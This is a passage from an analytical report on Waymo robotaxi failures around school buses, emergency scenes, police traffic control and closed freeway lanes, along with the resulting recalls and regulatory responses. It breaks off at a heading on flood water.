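The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, although some headlines have suggested that it has. Its preliminary account gives only the order of events. Shepardson's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* reports that the passing vehicles prompted the Waymo to send its question. That is possible, but the NTSB does not say why the car sent it, what images the agent received, how long the agent looked at them or why the answer was wrong.

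This was a different failure from the one in the recall, because the car didn't decide by itself that it was in the way. It would still have driven on after the agent's answer even if the recalled rule had been fixed perfectly.

### Four passing drivers as a cue

Other drivers' behaviour is often informative. If every car ahead swings out to the left, something is probably in the right-hand lane. The simulated planner described earlier inferred from a neighbouring driver's behaviour that a pedestrian might be crossing out of view. The same kind of inference would have been wrong on East Oltorf Street.

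A small calculation shows how quickly. Suppose that a car's cameras leave it 95% sure that the bus's signals are active, which is odds of 19 to 1. Suppose also that one driver in ten would pass a bus with active signals, while every driver would pass one whose signals are off. Each car that goes by then divides the odds by ten. After the first, the estimate drops to 66%, and after the second to 16%. By the fourth it is about 0.2%. (The numbers are invented, and nobody has reported that Waymo's software reasons like this.)

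The arithmetic is wrong because it treats the four drivers' decisions as independent. Drivers copy the car in front. They may also share a mistaken belief about the law, which is easy to get wrong because, as Blad notes, states differ on whether traffic must stop for a bus on a four-lane road. Four people who make the same mistake for the same reason provide little more evidence than one. Illegally passing a school bus is also common. Blad cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million illegal passes a year in the United States.

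So a car should give little weight to what other drivers do around a stopped school bus and rely mainly on the bus's lights and stop arms. An unnecessary wait would delay it by only a minute or so. Traffic streaming past a bus could mislead a human agent as well as software, though there's no evidence yet that this happened in Novi. The driver who followed the Waymo may have taken its departure as a sign that it was all right to go.

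### A person's answer as a safeguard

The stopped bus should have been an easy case for remote assistance. The car was already stationary, had flagged the situation as uncertain, and had sent a short question directly relevant to its next move. The safeguard failed because the one-word answer was wrong and the car acted on it.

A wrong no from the agent is much more dangerous than a wrong yes, because it sends the car past children, while a wrong yes makes the car wait behind a bus that isn't loading anyone. It would be reasonable to accept a yes from one person but require more for a no, such as a second agent's agreement or a fresh check that the bus's arms have folded away. The drawback is that a car might wait a long time behind a broken-down bus with its lights stuck on, so someone has to be able to release it.

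On 3 December 2025, less than six weeks before the wrong answer in Austin, NHTSA sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1*. The agency asked what role remote assistance plays around stopped school buses, and what criteria the ADS or the human agent uses to decide that a car may proceed.

How much one mistake matters depends on how often cars request help from agents. Waymo says its cars encounter thousands of school buses a week. If they encountered 5,000, requested help with one in ten, and agents wrongly answered no once in every 100 requests, there would be five wrong answers a week. At one in every 100,000 requests, there would be one about every four years.

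The companies won't provide the figures needed to tell these apart. In February 2026 Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies about their remote staff. Markey (2026) wrote to NHTSA on 31 March that they had refused to disclose how often those staff intervene. He also found that the companies differed in where the staff work, their qualifications and the standards for latency, the delay in the connection between the car and the remote worker. Location could matter in a case like Austin's if a worker in one state is unsure of another state's school bus laws. With a long delay, the worker would be judging a scene that has already changed.

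Markey accepts that remote assistance is not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup. He objects that the public cannot check how well it works or how much the cars depend on it, and he asked NHTSA to open an investigation. A company could fairly reply that frequent questions are a sign of caution, since a car that never sends any may be overconfident. This is a reason to publish the number of questions together with the number of wrong answers.

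### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo has said several times that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers do. When it announced the recall, it told Axios that the November update had made them better than human drivers (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). On 23 January its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident that its performance was "superior to human drivers".

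In a statement reported in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Peña cited thousands of safe encounters a week and no collisions in the cases under investigation. Peña also praised the district for reducing human violations from more than 10,000 a year. The absence of collisions is welcome, but it is weak evidence of safety because any driver, human or automated, very rarely hits a child beside a bus. The 10,000 is a total for all the human drivers in the district's area, who vastly outnumber Waymo's cars. Comparing the two groups requires the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus for each. Waymo's safety board looked at rates of human violations before deciding on the recall, but the filing gives no figures.

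Austin's school district had mailed more than 6,700 citations to all drivers since August 2025, according to NewsNation, and 19 of the violations, or about one in 350, were Waymo's. Waymos did better than the average driver if they made up more than one in 350 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and worse if they made up less. Outsiders don't know that share. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many times each of its cars has encountered a stopped school bus, but calculating the share would also require the number of encounters for all vehicles.

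In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman estimates that Waymo's record is "perhaps 10x worse" than that of human drivers. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope analysis, and it should be treated as no more than that. By the calculation above, it would mean that Waymos were only about one in 3,500 of the vehicles that met buses.

He also points out that only 2% of people caught by Austin's cameras reoffend, and that a person with dozens of violations would probably have lost their licence. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because a single piece of software drives the whole fleet and meets far more buses than any one person does. Even a very careful driver would collect several citations over that many encounters. But one correction to that software reaches every car, whereas a school district has no way to correct all human drivers at once. Repeated violations after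 a correction are therefore a worse sign for Waymo than the same number spread among thousands of people.

Koopman's more important argument is that if the behaviour was new in autumn 2025, the millions of miles driven before then did not predict how the new version would treat school buses, because the cars were running different software. Waymo's own filing supports this, since it traces the behaviour to a single release in August.

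The district and Koopman both think Waymo should have stopped driving at school bus times until it had a proven fix. Koopman also suggests less drastic measures, such as putting a safety driver in each car or using bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. Suspending service for about eight hours each school day would have been costly to Waymo and inconvenient for its passengers. Routing cars around known bus stops would have cost much less, and Waymo has not publicly explained why it didn't do that.

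### Whether the recall worked

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query, a formal review of whether a remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update.

This shows that the update did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced it. If, for example, there had been 20 incidents in the 13 weeks before the update was complete and 25 in the 50 weeks after it, most would have come after the update even though the weekly rate had fallen by about two-thirds. Austin's figures suggest some improvement. The district recorded 19 violations in the 12 and a half weeks to 14 November, or 1.5 a week, and five in the next two months, or about 0.6 a week. School holidays explain part of that drop, and with so few cases, chance could explain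 some of it too.

NHTSA's "majority" doesn't match the district's count, in which only five of 24 violations had come after 14 November. The agency must be counting a different set of incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the filing lists only eight citations from Austin and marks both the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential. Waymo's own reports may make up much of the rest of NHTSA's total.

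Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. Some passes may have gone unrecorded because a citation requires a camera or a witness. Schools were also closed for much of the summer. But every bus in Austin has cameras, so several school months without a citation there would be good evidence that the cars now wait for stopped buses.

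## Emergency scenes and police instructions

Emergency scenes have no standard sign like the red lights and stop arm of a stopped school bus, which look much the same everywhere. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of their cars interfering with police and other first responders. The agency had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognize flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, called this a functional insufficiency and rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases".

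The letter addressed the whole industry and gave no dates or places, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* clearly identifies Waymo as the company Morrison meant. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* cites a TechCrunch count of at least six incidents up to March 2026 in which responders had to take control of a Waymo.

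Morrison is right about frequency, at least for a fleet. If a car passed an emergency scene once every 3,000 miles (an invented figure), someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would pass four a year, while a fleet covering two million miles a week would pass more than 600 a week. But the scenes vary widely. One may be a single patrol car parked at an angle, and another may be six fire engines, a crowd and a hose across the road. Developers can prepare for emergency scenes in general, but they can't collect an example of every arrangement.

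### West Sixth Street, Austin

On 1 March 2026 a gunman killed three people and injured 15 at Buford's, a bar in Austin's nightlife district. According to the Austin Chronicle's account, based on a council hearing on 29 April, the first 911 call came in at 1:58 a.m. About eight minutes later a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route. The car was on its way to pick up a passenger nearby, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026).

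FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting* quotes Waymo as saying that the car had "identified a road blockage and began executing a U-turn", and that it "briefly yielded" when another ambulance appeared mid-turn. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* says the bystander's video shows the car inching forward without clearing the way. A police officer apparently spoke to Waymo through the car's outside speaker, then got in and drove it to a parking garage. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that this happened less than two minutes after the officer arrived.

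If Waymo's account is accurate, the car detected both the blockage and the ambulance. Turning round was a sensible response to the blockage, and drivers learn to stop for an ambulance, but they also learn to pull over first. On a street with 7 metres between the rows of parked cars, a car stopped alongside one row takes up about 2 metres and leaves 5. Stopped crossways, it takes up nearly 5 metres and leaves about 2, which is too narrow for an ambulance. The software seems to have treated yielding as not moving, when the ambulance needed the car to finish its turn.

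A second blockage followed a few minutes later. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances between Sixth and Seventh streets, but four or five Waymos were lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe, and ambulances backed up behind them. Matt Holmes, a battalion chief in the fire department, told the hearing that firefighters and police officers had tried for several minutes to wave the cars south. The cars left only after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

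Robert Luckritz, who heads the local ambulance service, told reporters that crews had reached the shooting within 57 seconds and that he did not believe the blockage had affected any patient. His assessment is fairly convincing for the car on Nueces Street, because other crews were already at the scene when it stopped. The Chronicle reports the city's reassurance only for that first blockage. It is less clear how much the line of cars at Guadalupe delayed the ambulances behind it.

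### When stopping is the harmful choice

Stopping is the usual safe default for an automated driving system because a stationary car can't run into anything, and it normally only delays other traffic. The earlier discussion of the Cruise crash compared the risk of injuring someone by moving with the harm of blocking the road. A waiting ambulance increases the harm of blocking the road. To use invented numbers, if an injury is 10,000 times as harmful as an ordinary blockage, the car should move only if the probability of causing an injury is below about one in 10,000. If blocking an ambulance is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary blockage, the threshold rises to about one in 100. A system that uses the first threshold in both situations will be too reluctant to move when an ambulance is waiting.

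The car also has to start moving out of the way early. An ambulance at 40 mph covers about 18 metres a second, so a car that needs 10 seconds to complete a turn and reach the kerb must begin when the ambulance is 180 metres away. If the car first waits 30 seconds for advice from a remote assistant, that distance grows to more than 700 metres, usually several junctions away and out of sight. Human drivers gain time by listening. A driver who hears a siren at a green light can wait before the junction and keep it empty.

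A self-driving car with several outside microphones can estimate which direction a siren is coming from by comparing when the sound reaches each one, although echoes from tall buildings make the estimate less reliable. The car still can't determine from the siren alone where the emergency vehicle is going.

In Austin on 14 September 2026, two months after NHTSA's letter, an empty Waymo blocked a fire engine that was trying to enter a hotel driveway with its lights flashing, and a person had to intervene. The account comes from AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck*, a short item on a car-enthusiast site about a hotel guest's video, so it is weak evidence for the details. The car may have failed to recognize the engine, or it may have recognized the engine and stopped to let it pass without inferring that the engine needed the space where the car was standing. A human driver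 would probably work this out from the engine's angle, its turn signal and the driveway.

At a fire, a driver has to combine even more clues. Holmes described a Waymo that entered a fire scene in October 2025, backed over a hose and was stuck there once the hose filled with pressurized water. An empty hose is a flat strip that a car can cross easily. A driver who sees a fire engine at one end and smoke at the other knows that the hose will soon be full and that firefighters' lives may depend on it. A detector that labels each object separately might correctly identify the engine, the smoke and the hose but miss how they are related.

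### Whose signals count

An officer directing traffic can overrule a traffic light, and drivers must follow the officer. To obey, an automated car has to get several things right in order:

1. It detects the person and decides whether they have authority.
2. It interprets the gesture, which may last only a second or two.
3. It works out whether the gesture is meant for it or for the car beside it.
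4. It sets aside the light or marking that the officer has overruled, but keeps to every other rule.
5. It continues to follow the instruction until the officer changes it or the car has left the junction.

The first step is difficult. The benchmark contest described earlier grouped police officers with all other pedestrians, which would remove the distinction a car needs here. Recognizing police uniforms solves only part of the problem, because firefighters and road workers also direct traffic. Anyone can buy a reflective vest, so a car that obeyed every person wearing one would be easy to hijack or send through a red light.

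Going by mistake is usually more dangerous than stopping by mistake, as it is at a stopped school bus. A car that misreads a wave and drives through a red light may hit crossing traffic. A cautious designer would therefore require stronger evidence for the car to go than to stop, but the car could then stay still while an officer is waving it on.

Lieutenant William White of the Austin police told the hearing that the department had noticed since July 2023 that automated vehicles struggled with human traffic control and complied more with traffic signals than with officers. Council member Zo Qadri said the city's concerns covered all the operators there, not only Waymo, according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026).

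A preference for traffic signals can't fully explain the line of cars at Guadalupe. Holmes said the light there cycled several times, so the cars presumably had a green light at some point and still didn't leave. They may have been yielding to the emergency vehicles around them, or waiting for one another.

Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis on 20 November 2026 over how they handled manually controlled intersections and closed freeway lanes. The recall shows that Waymo treated the cars' problem with human traffic control as a safety defect. This is compatible with the law professor Wansley's statement, made after KitKat's death, that the cars can interpret an officer's hand signals. They may do so correctly at most intersections but fail at others, or they may interpret a gesture correctly but give another rule more weight.

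### An arrest in Los Angeles and police tape in Phoenix

In two other cases, the cars had to work out where not to go. ABC7's *Waymo self-driving taxi takes passenger through active police scene in downtown LA* (2025) reports that a Waymo carrying a passenger drove through an arrest at First Street and Broadway at about 3:40 a.m. on 28 November 2025. Los Angeles police were arresting a suspect after chasing a stolen vehicle, in what they described as a high-risk felony arrest. Officers often have their guns drawn in such arrests, so most drivers who realized what was happening would want to get away.

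*Waymo driverless taxi takes passenger into apparent police standoff* (El-Bawab, Stone and Looft, 2025) reports the company's explanation that the car came to a street blocked by police vehicles, turned onto an open one where other vehicles were also driving, and was near the scene for "no more than 15 seconds". The police confirmed that they had not yet blocked off traffic and said that the car had not affected their tactics.

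The car apparently disobeyed no instruction, and some human drivers had taken the same street, but it did miss a cue. A street full of police vehicles is a reason to avoid the neighbouring streets as well. The car seems to have treated the blocked street as an obstacle to drive around, as it might treat a delivery truck.

Police and Waymo give different accounts of the Phoenix case, which happened on 20 November 2026, the day of the recall. Officers were investigating a crash that had seriously injured two people. According to police, the car drove through yellow tape and got stuck in the intersection, and an officer contacted Waymo's support staff, who guided it out (Focal News, *Waymo Robotaxi Crosses Police Tape at Phoenix Crash Scene, Prompting Safety Concerns*, 2026). *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* (Christiansen, 2026) also describes a car crossing the tape into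 a blocked intersection.

Waymo says its empty car had stopped while trying to turn right. An officer then strung tape from a traffic pole to the rear bumper of a police SUV. The tape came off the bumper and fell to the ground in front of the car, which inched forward. The officer stepped in front of it and signalled it to stop, and it did. After a call to Waymo, the car reversed and left by another route.

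Waymo's version is more favourable to the car, but it still describes a mistake. A driver who had just watched an officer tie up the tape would know that the road was still closed after the tape fell. Police tape is too weak to stop a car, so it works only because drivers understand that the police put it there to keep them out. Waymo says the car moved once the tape was no longer in its way, which suggests that the software treated the tape as an obstacle and did not recognise that the road was closed.

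The stop signal worked in Phoenix, whereas the signals to move had failed in Austin. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a system that needs less evidence to stop than to go would likely produce this difference.

### Moving the cars out of the way

The officer on Nueces Street could drive the car because Waymo's cars still have steering wheels and the company lets police use them. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a transport safety group in Texas, told The Texas Tribune that this option did not exist four years earlier. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) reports that a deputy constable in Dallas also took the wheel of an empty Waymo that was blocking crews on their way to a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building.

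An officer who reaches the car can take manual control quickly, but this takes the officer away from the emergency and depends on training. In March 2026, San Antonio's police and firefighters had quick-reference guides for automated vehicles, while Dallas was still working out its procedures. Tesla designed its Cybercab without a steering wheel or pedals, so an officer can't get in and drive it away. Austin's responders completed training on the Cybercab in September, according to *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches* (Leh, 2026).

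An electronic closure, or geofence, is meant to keep the cars away from an emergency. Officials send the company a boundary on a map, and the company directs its cars to stay outside it, so the cars don't need to recognize a siren, a uniform or a strip of tape. Austin expects companies to close off about 1,000 feet around a major emergency. Roger Patterson, a commander in the ambulance service, said the closure on 1 March came slowly and was "significantly smaller" than that. The car on Nueces Street was still heading for a pickup near the shooting about eight minutes after the first call, so a prompt closure might well have kept it away.

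Geofences have limits, though. Someone has to set the boundary and send it in the first minutes of an emergency, when responders are busiest. Cars already inside have to drive out, possibly along the streets that ambulances are using. And a geofence would not have helped in Los Angeles unless police had sent it before they closed the street.

### California's rules

California adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026, partly to carry out a 2024 state law, AB 1777. The table lists the main time limits that affect first responders. They come from California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) and the California State Assembly's briefing paper, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

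| What the company must do | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Answer a dedicated phone line for emergency officials | 30 seconds |
| Connect responders beside the car to remote staff by voice link | 30 seconds |
| Direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area that officials have closed electronically | 2 minutes |
| Send the DMV a police notice that one of its cars broke a traffic law | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer reports a clear danger of injury |

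The staff who answer must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle, so a general call centre would not be enough. A time limit for answering is also needed. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, one dispatcher was on hold with Waymo for 53 minutes. At Guadalupe in Austin, a quick voice link might have saved responders most of the time they spent on hand signals. It would have helped less on Nueces Street, where the officer cleared the road within two minutes.

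The company must issue its order within two minutes, but the cars do not have to be gone by then. An earlier draft defined the closed area as one where automated vehicles were prohibited from driving. Commenters objected that this went further than the 2024 law, and California DMV changed the definition to an area that the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid. The DMV took a stricter tone in its announcement, saying that cars inside must leave, no others may enter, and violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension.

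The police notice exists because a driverless car has no driver to ticket. An officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers, and the company passes it on to the DMV. The Assembly paper points out that police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the department relies on companies to report their own violations. The rules also set no penalty for a notice. The paper gives 1 January 2026 as the starting date, but the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech gives 1 July, which is more plausible because the state adopted the rules in April.

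The DMV can now take stronger action by limiting where, when and with how many cars a company operates. In November 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after they drove into a construction zone and one tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

Since the end of May 2026, self-driving car companies have needed state authorization to carry passengers in Texas, and they must give the state a plan that tells emergency responders how to deal with their cars. Texas cities can't make their own rules for these cars, so Austin can ask companies for faster geofencing but can't require it.

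### After NHTSA's letter

NHTSA told developers that it would schedule meetings by the end of July 2026 to hear their solutions. Neither the letter nor the agency's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, committed it to publishing their proposals. NHTSA threatened enforcement in the letter but specified no penalty, and Axios noted at the time that the agency had not opened a safety investigation. Waymo declined to comment to Axios.

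Waymo had been more forthcoming with officials in Texas. It sent nobody to Austin's April hearing, but told the Chronicle that it had answered all questions about 1 March and had given the city and state a "detailed and confidential overview", including planned improvements to its emergency procedures. Because the overview is confidential, outsiders can't check those improvements.

There is little sign so far that these incidents have become less common. The fire-engine standoff, the Phoenix tape and the November recall all came after the meetings were due. Austin's count of problems with automated vehicles rose from 230 in early March to 248 in the Chronicle's later report, but this doesn't show whether emergency incidents became more common. The count also includes collisions and near misses, the city doesn't verify the reports, and a widely shared video probably leads more people to send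 them in. Fleets have also grown, so the number of incidents could rise even if each car caused fewer of them.

California's new reports should be more useful. When a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it, the company must state how long it was there, whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle and whether several of its cars were stuck at once. Companies must also report their mileage, so readers could calculate how often these incidents happen per mile. The figures would not include incidents that end without anyone taking over, such as the drive past the arrest in Los Angeles.

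Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports doesn't think the public should have to wait for such data. In Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting*, he argues that a system that can't handle lights and sirens in a crisis should be out of service until its maker proves that it can. Adie Tomer of the Brookings Institution points instead to the cars' lower fatality rate, which he expects to improve further. If Tomer is right, withdrawing the whole fleet could also lead to deaths. Makers could also provide the proof Lohr wants by testing the cars in staged emergencies with real fire engines and police officers, rather than relying on what happens in real ones.

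## Closed freeway lanes and flooded roads

By Waymo's count, its cars entered freeway work zones or closed lanes 24 times between April and November 2026. Freeway closures should be easier to recognize than emergency scenes, because road crews plan many of them in advance and mark them with standard signs and cones. In April, another Waymo car detected flood water on a road in San Antonio, Texas, slowed down and drove on. That car had the information it needed to stop, and some of the cars on the freeways probably did too.

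### Thirteen entries in April and May

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better ways to track and respond to closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes closed for construction. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who wrote the next day that his Waymo had "blasted through cones", swerved around huge trucks and sped away from the police. He felt "utterly helpless". This is one rider's account, and his video is mostly audio.

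Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. It told NHTSA that the system had wrongly put avoiding other dangers on the freeway ahead of staying out of the work zone, had not recognized the zone, or both. The first explanation would mean that other aims outweighed the cue, and the second that the system missed or misunderstood it. For the Phoenix cars, Waymo mentioned only a failure to recognize the signs. It did not name the other hazards or say how many of the Bay Area cars each explanation covers.

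A self-driving car can detect every cone and still fail to recognize that a lane is closed. On a fast road, the gaps between cones are usually several car lengths long, so a car can fit through. Human drivers stay out because they see the row of cones as a line, and because they have usually passed warning signs and a flashing arrow. A map made before the closure shows the lane as open. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) points out that sudden changes to a road can make such maps conflict with what the sensors detect, leaving the car to interpret displaced cones, temporary barriers and workers' signals.

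### How a small change in weights reverses the choice

Many planners score each possible path for every kind of trouble it might bring, multiply each score by a weight, and pick the path with the lowest total. The example below uses invented numbers because Waymo has not published how its planner weighs a closure.

A truck ahead brakes sharply. The next lane is empty, but a row of cones separates it from the car's own lane. The car can brake and stay behind the truck, or it can move between two cones. Let h be the danger from other traffic on a path, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let p be the system's estimate of the probability that the path runs through a closed lane, and w the weight that the planner gives to closures:

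cost = 10 × h + w × p

Staying has h = 0.3 and p = 0, so its cost is 3 for any w. Moving over has h = 0.05, so its cost is 0.5 + w × p.

| Weight on closures (w) | Estimated probability that the lane is closed (p) | Cost of staying | Cost of moving over | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 3.0 | 2.9 | Drive between the cones |
| 3.5 | 80% | 3.0 | 3.3 | Stay in lane |
| 3.5 | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 | Drive between the cones |
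| 20 | 60% | 3.0 | 12.5 | Stay in lane |

Raising the weight from 3 to 3.5 keeps the car out of the work zone. But if the system's estimated probability that the lane is closed then falls, the car drives in again. The car can therefore enter a work zone either because its priorities are wrong or because it recognises the closure poorly.

In most traffic, one path scores much better than the others, so changing one weight by half a point doesn't affect which path the planner chooses. The change matters only when the best paths have similar scores, so engineers could test a planner over many ordinary miles without discovering that the weight is too low.

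A very large weight, as in the last row, also causes problems. With a weight of 20, the car would stay behind the truck even if it put the probability of a closure at only 15%, so a few stray cones could keep it out of an open lane. Suppose a wrong-way driver is approaching and the danger of staying rises to 1. The penalty for staying is 10 and the penalty for moving over is still 12.5, so the car remains in the oncoming driver's path. Most people would swerve between the cones, unless they noticed workers there. The right choice depends on how serious the hazard is and what lies behind the cones, and a fixed weight doesn't account for either.

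### What the June update changed

Waymo began installing the remedy on 16 June and finished on 29 June. It told NHTSA that the new software would:

- recognize freeway construction zones better
- give them more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards
- slow the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone
- respond better to emergency vehicles when the car may be in a construction zone.

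Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned construction zones, make its cars less likely to enter them, and let remote assistance do more if a car does enter one.

Slowing when the car "may" be in a construction zone is probably the most useful of these changes, because it works before the system is certain. With the half-second delay and hard braking assumed at the start of this report, a car needs about 75 metres to stop from 65 mph and about 25 metres from 35 mph. If a worker steps out from behind a truck 40 metres ahead, the car can stop in time only at the lower speed. But a car that slows suddenly on an open freeway because of a cone that fell off a truck may cause a crash behind it.

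Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, but Barmann reported on 30 July that its cars would return to Bay Area freeways only in the following days.

### Eleven more entries in the autumn

On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, presumably including these three.

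Waymo responded on 6 November by narrowing the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, so that they would encounter fewer closures. Three days later, according to Infobae, three more Waymo cars drove into lanes that crews had closed with cones for roadworks.

| Date in 2026 | What Waymo's cars did | How Waymo or California responded |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving for a time |
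| 18 May | Seven drove between cones in the Bay Area | Waymo restricted it again and issued a recall |
| 25 June | Began returning to freeways | Waymo finished installing the update four days later |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entered closed lanes | Waymo narrowed its freeway operations |
| 9 November | Three more entered closed lanes | California barred driverless Waymos from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere |
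| 19 November | None drove passengers on freeways | Waymo filed a second freeway recall, of 4,488 vehicles |

Like the school bus update, the June update did not end the problem but may have reduced it. Judging this from the totals would require knowing how many closures the cars encountered. The failure on 9 November is easier to judge because Waymo had changed its operations specifically to keep its cars away from closed lanes, and the change failed within three days.

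### A traffic break on Interstate 280

The day after the Burlingame entries, a Waymo came up behind a traffic break on northbound Interstate 280. In a traffic break, police slow or stop all traffic on a freeway for a few minutes so that someone can clear a hazard ahead. One or more patrol cars turn on their lights, move in front of the traffic, and weave slowly across the lanes or drive side by side so that nobody can pass. This opens a stretch of empty road ahead of them.

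There are no signs for any of this, so drivers recognize it from how the patrol cars move. An officer trying to get somewhere would not weave across four lanes at 20 mph, so the weaving must be meant for the traffic behind. Drivers can also see that others are hanging back and that the road beyond the patrol cars is empty at an hour when it should be busy.

Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the California Highway Patrol was clearing debris near John Daly Boulevard. Someone in the first row of traffic filmed the Waymo as it edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder. An officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo returned to the line. The Highway Patrol told reporters that it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

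The car evidently detected the patrol cars, since it did not hit them and was looking for a way around. It may have handled them as slow vehicles with a clear road beyond. A planner that rewards progress would favor the empty stretch ahead, even though it was empty because the patrol cars were holding traffic back. The correct response to flashing lights also depends on the situation. A driver approaching a patrol car parked on the shoulder with its lights on should slow down, move over a lane and pass, but a driver behind a traffic break must not pass.

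The other drivers were also a better guide here than on East Oltorf Street in Austin, where four drivers passed a stopped school bus before the Waymo did. Others can learn little about a rule from a driver who breaks it to save time. But when a whole row of drivers accepts a delay with an open road in front of them, they probably have a reason.

The June update might not have helped even if it had worked perfectly. Waymo had said the update improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles when a car may be in a construction zone, but these officers were clearing debris from an ordinary stretch of freeway.

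Waymo filed another recall on 19 November for a related failure, involving police officers who direct traffic by hand. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, summarizes the filing and describes the May collision behind it. A Waymo correctly interpreted an officer's signal to stop and waited before the line. Passing vehicles then hid the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car set off without a signal to go and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind the ones blocking its view. The system did not retain the instruction to stop while the officer was out of sight. Waymo had finished updating its cars to address this by 6 November.

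### California's restriction and Waymo's suspension

California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November, and the order became public on 17 November. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order applies to both carrying passengers and driverless testing. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesman for the department, told Kelety that Waymo's driverless freeway operations were "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering construction zones containing workers and equipment.

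On the same day, Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. It said the pause was "to evaluate our performance", according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Its cars still drive on city streets, and it continues to test on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the restriction will last until Waymo shows the department that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This requirement is broader than fixing the response to cones. It does not specify how many closures the cars would have to handle correctly, or whether they would have to do so on test tracks or on real freeways. On 30 November Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on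 a final remedy for the freeway recall. The interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways, and Waymo has not said when they will return.

### Eleven entries and no collisions

In response to the department, a Waymo spokesperson said the recent encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. The company later said the same of all the events that led to the new freeway recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

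The absence of collisions in the 11 entries, which nobody has disputed, suggests that the cars kept avoiding individual obstacles after entering a closed lane. But 11 is a small sample. Even if each entry independently had a one in ten chance of leading to a collision, there would be a 31% chance of seeing none in 11 entries (0.9 multiplied by itself 11 times). That rate would be alarming with workers on foot nearby. Waymo had told NHTSA in the spring recall that driving at speed in a construction zone makes collisions more likely.

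Luck may also have played a part, since entering a closed lane is far less dangerous if the crew is working half a mile further on. According to Infobae, transport unions and road workers' associations have warned that crews often prevent accidents by making visual contact with a driver, which they can't do when the car has no driver.

La Nación's *El DMV de California prohíbe vehículos sin conductor en las autopistas* cites a Federal Highway Administration figure of about 850 deaths in American work-zone crashes in 2024. About a fifth of the victims were pedestrians or workers, so most were probably people in vehicles. Human drivers must have caused nearly all of these crashes, which is a fair point in Waymo's defence. But the total covers every kind of work-zone crash and doesn't show how often people drive into closed lanes. Waymo's low overall crash rate, which a later section examines,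 doesn't show how often its cars do so either, because entering a closed lane without a collision doesn't change the rate.

### Flood water on a 40 mph road
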